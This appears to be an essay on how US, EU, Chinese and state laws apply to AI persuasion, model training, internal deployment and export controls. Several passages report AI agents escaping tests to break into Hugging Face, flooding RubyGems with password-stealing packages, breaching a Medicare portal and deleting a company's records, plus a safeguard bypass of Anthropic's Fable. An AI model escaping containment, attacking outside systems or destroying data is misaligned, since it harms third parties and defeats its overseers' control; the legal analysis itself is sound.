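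Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive, so a state should defend the label as a way to let people know what they are talking to, not as protection against being convinced. A label also wouldn't have helped the users whom Velez and his colleagues tried to persuade, because they already knew they were talking to a chatbot but didn't know about its instructions. A duty to disclose that a campaign has paid for a chatbot's arguments would resemble the rule requiring sponsorship notices on political advertisements, which the Supreme Court upheld by eight votes to one in 2010. A duty to disclose a developer's own general leanings would be much harder to write.

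Networks of fake accounts combine automation with false identity. In 2018 American prosecutors charged staff of a Russian company who had posed as American activists online. The charges were conspiracy to defraud the United States and, for some, identity theft, so the case concerned their deception rather than their opinions. None of the Russian defendants stood trial. Since 2024 a federal rule has banned selling fake followers for commercial purposes. An American campaign that invents 5,000 local voters is a harder case, because it may lie about who is speaking without taking anyone's money. A ban might survive a constitutional challenge if it covered invented people on any subject and left real people free to use pseudonyms.

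That leaves scale, which alarms people most about AI but is the worst of the five targets for regulation. A newspaper doesn't lose protection when it gains a million readers. In *Meyer v. Grant* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Colorado's ban on paying people to collect signatures for ballot petitions, partly because it limited how many voters a campaign could reach. To avoid this problem, the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute would base protection on how much a human contributed to the output. A journalist who has AI tidy her article would keep her protection, but a campaign operative who uses many AI agents to write and test thousands of messages would not, because she contributed nothing to any particular message and couldn't predict it. But a campaign doesn't know exactly what its volunteers will say on the doorstep either. The comparison is imperfect because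 volunteers have rights of their own and agents don't, but the campaign has still chosen whom to support.

Another way to limit scale is to make chatbots write as slowly and briefly as people, which removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters in the experiments. Requiring this of every chatbot would make them far less useful for translation, programming and everything else, but a rule limited to political conversations would face strict scrutiny because it would single out a subject.

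Mass communication is easier to regulate when it intrudes on people. Federal law bans most automated calls to mobile phones unless the recipient has agreed to them. Political consultants challenged the ban, and in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down an exception for collecting government debts but left the rest of the ban in place, including for political calls. The FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the same law. Legislators could try a similar rule for AI agents that send unsolicited messages, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that the user chose to open.

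### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI outright since February 2025. Article 5 of its AI Act applies when all of these are true:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
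4. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The effect alone satisfies the third element, so regulators don't have to prove that anyone meant to distort behaviour.

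The ban is still narrow. A chatbot that is openly persuasive and argues honestly does not meet the second element, however many minds it changes. The hidden instruction about basic income might count as deceptive, but a one-point shift in opinion is hardly a material distortion of behaviour. It is also unclear whether voting differently is a significant harm, since the Act's preamble mentions mainly health and financial interests. The Act separately classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which brings duties but not a ban. It also requires developers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Unlike California's rule, this requirement isn't limited to sales and votes.

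European judges can also decide a case without first settling whether an AI output counts as protected expression, because European law allows proportionate limits on expression. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false information in its AI-written search summaries. Navaroli reports that the court treated the text as the product of an algorithm, not as anyone's belief.

An American court would be unlikely to treat the European ban on manipulative AI as a law about conduct, because the ban depends on how words affect their readers. The term "manipulative" is also vague enough to deter honest campaigners. A ban limited to deception that costs people money or endangers their health would stand a better chance.

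### Persuasion that law could treat as conduct

American law can probably treat AI persuasion as conduct when the operator cheats or intrudes. That covers taking money by lying, imitating a real person's voice, passing software off as people, and calling people who haven't agreed to be called. A statute could forbid each of these whether the AI agent praises the governor or attacks her.

The law could not treat the conversations in which the models were most persuasive as conduct. In these, a willing adult opens a chatbot, reads 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and changes her mind. Even if Salib is right that nobody is speaking, she is still listening, and the government would be restricting what she hears because it might convince her.

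Secretly slanting a popular chatbot falls somewhere between conduct and speech. A state probably can't forbid the slant, any more than it can order a newspaper to be balanced. It may be able to require the developer to disclose when someone else has paid for the slant. Even without a new law, outsiders can look for a slant by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers.

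## Which act a statute names

A legislature that regulates AI as conduct has to specify which acts the law covers. It can attach duties to training a model, using it inside the company, offering it for sale, publishing its weights or exporting it, and a developer may do these things many months apart.

Suppose a large American developer starts training a model in January. Its staff begin using the model in May and test its hacking ability in July, and customers in America and Europe get access in September. When the developer first has a duty under each law depends on which act the law's verb names.

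| Law | The act that brings in the developer | First duty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Has "trained, or initiated the training of" a very large model | January |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | Deploying a model, which included the developer's own use | Before May |
| EU AI Act | "Placing on the market" | September on a literal reading, January on the European Commission's |
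| California's AB 2013 | Making a system "publicly available to Californians" | September |
| MONITOR Act, a bill in Congress | Releasing an advanced model | Before September |

In 2026 the most serious known incidents happened at the July stage, which most of these laws don't mention.

### Placing a model on the market

The European Union's AI Act works like the EU's product safety laws, which control goods when a company brings them to market. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, as large language models can. Placing it on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or for free.

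Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists examples of placing a model on the market from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company can do this by offering the model through an app or a cloud service, handing over a physical copy, or uploading it to a public site for download. It can also do this by using the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

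Article 2 of the Act exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Act still covers testing in real-world conditions, but its definition of such testing describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that description.

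The Act has no separate verb for publishing weights, because publishing them is one way of placing a model on the market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that academics who post their models and code alongside their papers may come under the Act, even though it is meant not to interfere with research. The Act may therefore be more likely to apply to a doctoral student who shares a modest model than to a company that does not release a far more capable one.

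The Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, nevertheless thinks duties start during training. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines say a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the main stage in which the model learns to predict text. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for computing power, and it may learn this before the run ends. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, starting with that first run and continuing until the model's "retirement".

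The AI Act exempts development but imposes duties that begin with training, and the two can fit together. A carmaker has to design the brakes properly years before it sells the car, though inspectors may have no power over the car until then. Similarly, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, some legal writers think a developer has to follow the Act's rules while it is still building a model for Europe, but the regulator can't enforce them until the launch. That reading doesn't reconcile the exemption with the duties for a model that the company never means to sell.

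### Agents that escaped before release

According to LawAI, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the July 2026 test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and 700 of them took part in the attack. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI described as "not intended for public release".

A few weeks later, on August 2, the Commission gained further powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In October it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it had decided that the documents they handed over voluntarily weren't enough. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that in its first round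 of requests the Commission asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act gives the Commission any power over these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing models. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes from a test.

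An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing.

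Scannell has the better argument on the text. A break-in isn't a supply, and OpenAI wasn't doing business with Hugging Face when the agents got in. The official's test is where the damage happens, but the Act's wording depends on what the company does. Similarly, a law on the sale of medicines wouldn't normally cover a virus that escapes from a laboratory, even though the virus is a public danger.

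But the Commission may not need the official's theory, because the exemption for testing ends once a model reaches the market. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI released that model to the public on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement could bring the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part. Anthropic might have a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which it also released to the public and which deleted a real company's records during a test. Much could depend on the dates, and OpenAI could also point out that the breach happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

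Matteo Pistillo works through the harder case of a model that stays inside the company. The safety lab Apollo Research describes such models as "not obviously within the scope" of the Act, but Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out a way to include them:

1. A company that gives its own staff an AI agent puts an AI system into service, because the Act's definition of that phrase includes supplying a system for one's own use.
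2. The Act's preamble says that a developer who builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, has placed the model on the market.
3. The duties for general-purpose models therefore begin when the staff start using the agent.

He adds that it would be strange for the Act to cover internal systems but leave out those built on general-purpose models, because it would then apply to a company's weaker tools and exempt its most capable ones.

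This argument is good for an agent that writes a company's software every day but weaker for a test. The same passage of the preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The first step requires use in the EU, so a company whose staff run the agent only in San Francisco might avoid it.

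A company could try to rely on the exemption for scientific research instead. The Act doesn't define the term, so Pistillo looks to the EU's law on chemicals, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. That law defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. If judges took a similar approach, a developer improving a commercial model would have trouble qualifying, as would one whose agents had got out of the laboratory.

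The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for AI systems such as medical software. It covers deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights law. A computer break-in may fall outside this definition if "property" means physical things. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind a court.

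OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the Commission. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the May incident. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why it didn't. Either way, the regulator relies on companies to report their own incidents, and each company has to interpret an unclear duty when deciding what to report.

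No court had ruled on any of this by December 6, 2026. The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Its unnamed sources suggested that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks during internal research, which seems a more modest theory than the one about escaped viruses. This theory would fit the Commission's view that duties run from the start of training, but the Commission would still have to explain why the exemption for testing doesn't apply.

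### Training and internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 comes closest to naming training. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who has begun to train a model above a set size, counting the computing power the person "intends to use". A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, even if it never sells the model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it extends to weights that are only stored.

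The duties are much lighter than this breadth suggests. The largest developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They also have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of the risks of internal use. The law sets no minimum safety standard for the plans, and the state can't use it to stop a training run.

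A developer must also report "critical safety incidents", but LawAI objects that three of the four kinds require physical harm to have already happened. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. That category would not have covered the most notorious loss of control so far, at Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, which a developer can easily dispute.

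The European law has a strong regulator but uses a narrow verb, and it would have been more useful in July 2026 with a verb as broad as the Californian law's. The Californian law mainly requires documents and would have been more useful then with a stronger regulator.

Defining the law's reach by the model is also a problem. SB 53's reporting duty applies only to incidents involving a model above its size threshold, and public information doesn't show whether OpenAI's internal model was that large. LawAI recommends attaching the duty to the developer, so that a company that has trained one very large model must report incidents involving any of its general models, including those still in training. LawAI would also make escapes and autonomous cyberattacks reportable whether or not they do any harm. These changes are sensible because an investigator can usually establish whether an agent left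 its test environment, while "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion. The governor had already told state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of reportable incidents.

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, such as having an agent write code for its engineers. But the definition left out training and evaluation, so the ban would probably not have covered the tests that went wrong. It would have covered OpenAI's agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal while doing research for the company, if a court regarded that work as ordinary use.

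Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the ban. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) notes that the act imposes requirements similar to California's. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days under SB 53.

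### X.AI v. Bonta

A law that requires only documents doesn't stop anyone from training a model, but it raises a separate First Amendment problem, because forcing a company to publish something regulates what the company says.

The first court test concerns a different Californian law, AB 2013. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any generative AI system that the public can use. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as who owns the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. Although the summary describes training, the duty to post it depends on the system being available to the public, so a company that trains a model on the same data but lets only its own staff use the model doesn't have to publish anything.

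xAI sued California's attorney general as the law took effect at the start of 2026. The company said the law unconstitutionally compelled it to speak, would expose its trade secrets and was too vague to follow. It also argued that the state wanted to influence what its models say by putting pressure on the data that goes into them.

On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Much of his reasoning concerned commercial speech, which usually means advertising and other speech connected with a sale. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, but they apply an easier test to laws on commercial speech. Bernal thought these summaries were probably commercial speech, even though xAI wasn't advertising anything in them, because they would give customers information about an actual or possible purchase. Someone choosing a model for medical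 questions, for example, might want to know whether the developer had trained it on medical data.

He rejected the argument about influencing the models' views for lack of evidence. xAI had quoted a complaint about biased data from a union federation that supported the bill, but the statute itself does not mention bias. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, he saw no plan in the law "to regulate or censor models" because of their data.

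Bernal chose the harder of two easier tests for commercial speech. Under the more lenient one, from the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* ruling, a government can require factual and uncontroversial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome. He might have been inclined to say that AB 2013 met that test, but the Supreme Court has hardly used it outside misleading advertising, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a court also considers whether the state is demanding more than it needs. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on that point once there was more evidence, so his ruling for the state was fairly cautious.

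xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California has told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in openness, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The law stays in force in the meantime.

The appeal could affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act too. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked two California laws, one that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation, and one that made online services give their opinion on the risk of children seeing harmful content. It applied strict scrutiny to both because it did not regard the required reports as commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold conclude that legislators should ask for facts, not judgments, and connect those facts to a product where they can. A list of datasets fits that advice well, but a plan for preventing catastrophes fits it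 less well because the developer has to say which dangers it considers serious, and some developers think the whole subject is exaggerated.

Bernal's reasoning also works better for some acts than for others. When a law applies because a company offers a model to the public, the state can point to customers who may use the information. The state can't do this when the law applies because a company has started training a model or uses one internally, since neither act involves customers. California would need another reason to require summaries of internal risk. It has a reasonable one, because the summaries go to a state emergency office rather than the public, and governments have long required confidential reports from chemical plants and banks.

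### Proportionality in Europe

A European court would not have to classify the speech first. Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression. Article 13 requires scientific research to be "free of constraint", and the US Constitution has no equivalent. But Article 52 lets legislators limit these rights if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, and is necessary and proportionate to a genuine public aim.

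Suppose a law required an outside engineer to check that a hacking test was isolated from the internet before it began. An American judge would first ask whether running the test was expression. If it was only conduct, the state would need little more than a rational reason for the rule. A European judge could accept that the test was protected as scientific research, then ask whether the check helped prevent break-ins, whether a less burdensome rule would work as well, and whether the burden on researchers was too great for what the check achieved. Both judges would probably uphold the rule.

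The difference matters more for a severe rule, such as a ban on training above a certain size. If an American court classified training as conduct, the developer would have almost no constitutional argument. A European developer could still argue that the ban restricted research out of proportion to the danger. But American speakers have firmer protection once a court decides that they are speaking, because strict scrutiny leaves judges much less room to balance their rights against the government's aims.

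### The bills in Congress and the June order

Federal legislators have proposed broader government powers than California has. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in which of a developer's acts they would control.

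Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Release is easy to identify, and just before it is the last chance to stop a developer from publishing weights that nobody can get back. But OpenAI never planned to release the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have needed approval. The requirement also gives companies some reason to keep their best models in-house, where staff can use them without approval. If a court regarded models as speech, Schiff's bill would raise prior restraint problems more directly than the other two.

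Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would regulate development most extensively. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe a test before the model reached any customer. Its liability rule would apply when a model did something to outsiders that its developer had not intended, so a victim like Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone had released the model. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow. This power comes closer to controlling training than anything in the other two proposals, and a court would examine it much more closely than an inspection. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

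Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards for developers. It relies on the evaluations and on the power to block a dangerous model. Developers would have fewer rules to follow in advance, and the bill would interfere less with ordinary development than Schiff's approval rule. But companies would find it harder to predict what would get a model blocked, and an American court that thought speech was involved would want to see some standard for that decision.

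President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 also concerns the period before release, but it makes government review voluntary. The administration had opposed such reviews until the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding ways into computers. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models.

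A review avoids most constitutional objections if it really is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models, so developers have reason to wonder what would happen if they declined. Critics quoted by Platformer also worried that officials might hold back models whose answers they considered "woke". That would be viewpoint censorship. A developer would have a much better chance of proving such censorship in court if a statute named the act under review and limited the review to abilities such as hacking.

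### Exporting a model from China

China regulates AI at home mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and expressly exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The rules therefore don't cover a Chinese laboratory that only tests a model internally, much as Scannell thinks the AI Act doesn't cover a European one.

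On October 16, 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry proposed controls on a different act, export. Its draft would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some connected with models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas. The draft would exempt technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry publishes a final list.

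The verb "export" has little to do with how dangerous an agent is. A model that escaped from a test in Beijing and broke into a company in Singapore would have crossed a border, but its developer wouldn't have exported it in any ordinary sense. The draft also leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese company could let a customer in Singapore use a restricted model on servers in China without a licence, but would need one to put the same model on servers in Singapore.

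## Whether access to a running model is an export

The order that the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June 2026 treated access to a model as an export, unlike China's draft. It required the company to get a licence before foreigners could use two of its models. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market. Whether it had the power to do so depends on what, if anything, leaves the country when a computer in Virginia answers a question typed in Toronto.

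### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations, for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to apply for a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including foreign members of Anthropic's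 own staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the UK AI Security Institute, which was evaluating them.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and its programmers include Canadians who work in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argues that the order went beyond the government's powers under three statutes, including the one on export controls.

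Three days later, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed unavailable until July 1, the day after he withdrew the whole order.

Frenkel and Swanson of *The New York Times* report that, as terms of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Legion then dropped its case, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

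### Two accounts of the risk

The government never published its evidence. The fullest version of its case came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, who is quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a related fear, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

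Some reports traced the order to a call from Amazon's chief executive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to the government's own assessment of the risks.

Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company reported that every model it tested could produce the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new filter, which stops the bypass more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved its release beforehand.

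These accounts are partly about different things, since Anthropic measured what one bypass had exposed, while officials may have worried about what the next one would expose. The model behind Fable's safeguards is the same as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also concedes that somebody will probably one day find a bypass that unlocks a wide range of those abilities.

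That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it applied equally on July 1, when Fable returned to the public, because a filter against one known method does little about unknown ones. Outsiders can't tell whether the government thought Anthropic's other promises reduced the larger risk or whether the risk had never been as grave as Sacks claimed.

### What the export rules cover

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control the export of civilian goods, software and technology that could threaten national security. The department does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include sending an item out of the country in any manner. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export.

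If a chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer who is there on a work visa, it has legally exported the designs to India, even if they never leave the building. The rule doesn't apply when the recipient is an American citizen, a permanent resident or someone with certain protected status, such as a refugee.

The rule on deemed exports does not cover object code. The Texan company can give the same engineer a compiled program without making a deemed export, though emailing the program to India would still be an ordinary export. The exclusion makes sense if the rule's purpose is to protect know-how, which is much easier to get from source code.

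Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security
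- a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia

Brian Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) notes that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Egan calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it barred every foreign national in the world from models that had faced no export restrictions before. The military intelligence regulation is a poor fit for an order this broad because it names particular countries.

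The other ground has a procedural problem. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology, and on what authority it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. That fairly describes how the department normally uses these letters, but the members had asked about a requirement in the statute.

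Even if both grounds were sound, a court would still have to find an export, meaning something that the rules cover and that passed from Anthropic to its foreign users.

### Weights

A model's weights are the easiest thing to fit into the export rules, because emailing the file to Toronto would send valuable technology out of the country. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest match for the government's authority.

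The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of advanced models on the export control list and capped exports of AI chips to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and nobody ever enforced it. Lutnick's Commerce Department had therefore given up the only rule written for model weights a year before it looked for a way to control a model.

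But Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, while the weights stay on servers. A control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein thinks it might even backfire by shutting out researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

When Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that weights aren't speech, he compared them with object code. If a judge accepted that comparison here, even a foreign employee working as an engineer in San Francisco might be able to handle the weights without a deemed export. The government would do better to argue that weights are information and so count as technology. But the law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter names no such item.

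### Answers

The model's answer may itself be the export. If Mythos gives a user in Toronto instructions for breaking into a particular kind of server, those instructions have crossed the border, and they may be information necessary for using hacking software that the rules already control. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of "technology" arguably covers such answers.

This theory avoids the question of whether a user has received something, but it covers very little of what people do with a chatbot. A lasagne recipe isn't controlled technology, and neither is most of the legal drafting that Legion's customers wanted. The regulations also exempt published information, so an answer that only repeated a publicly known flaw could be exempt.

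Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular answers, and that the answers the department was worried about didn't exist yet when it sent the letter. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it.

This theory could have suited a narrower order. For instance, the department might have required a licence for answers containing working attack code and left Anthropic to block them. That order would in effect have regulated the filters, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters worked.

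### Use of a remote model

Lutnick's order restricted use, so the government has to explain why its own past advice doesn't apply. In October 2008 BIS received a letter asking about cloud computing, in which customers run programs on somebody else's machines over the internet. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that providing computing capacity is a service and not subject to the export regulations, because the provider isn't sending the user any goods, software or technology. It added that the provider therefore didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. Seventeen years later, Anthropic had to turn off two models because it had no way of checking its customers' nationalities.

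A second opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covered people who use finished software in the cloud without downloading it, which is closer to using Claude. The user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. The opinion concluded that this involves no export of software.

The Harvard Law Review essay applies the same reasoning to Fable. A user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so the essay considers it a big stretch to say that Anthropic has released them.

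The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, so that the copy picks up many of the original's skills. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If enough answers amount to the model, giving someone access to it may be equivalent to handing it over.

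The essay responds by pointing to how export regulations treat object code. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat access to a chatbot as an export merely because extraction is possible, when the same possibility doesn't make sharing object code one.

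That comparison is good but imperfect, because it comes from the rule for foreigners inside the country, and sending object code abroad is an export in any case. Distillation may also be a more practical way to copy a model than reverse engineering is to copy a program. The bigger weakness in the government's argument is that distillation needs answers in bulk. That could justify limits on customers who send millions of suspicious questions, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian couldn't ask a single question.

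In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS didn't already have the power to control such use. That is reasonable, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

### The best case for the order

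The government's strongest argument is that a customer of Mythos may come away with something new, such as a method of attacking a foreign ministry's network. The cloud companies of 2009 rented out machines, and their customers supplied the programs and data. Getting such a method from Mythos is more like consulting an American expert by telephone than like renting a computer.

The advisory opinions do not rule out treating access to a running model as an export. The 2009 opinion accepted that instructions and consulting can be controlled technology, although it concerned advice on how to use rented machines. The 2014 opinion noted that "there may be export of technology" even where no software is exported. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier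 model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

The definitions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* set out how much of its power the government has used, without defining the limit of that power. The Act might therefore allow the department to control remote use, even if the definition of an export doesn't cover it. But the department would still have to extend the definition, normally by publishing a rule. Lutnick's letter relied on a regulation for items that already come under the rules.

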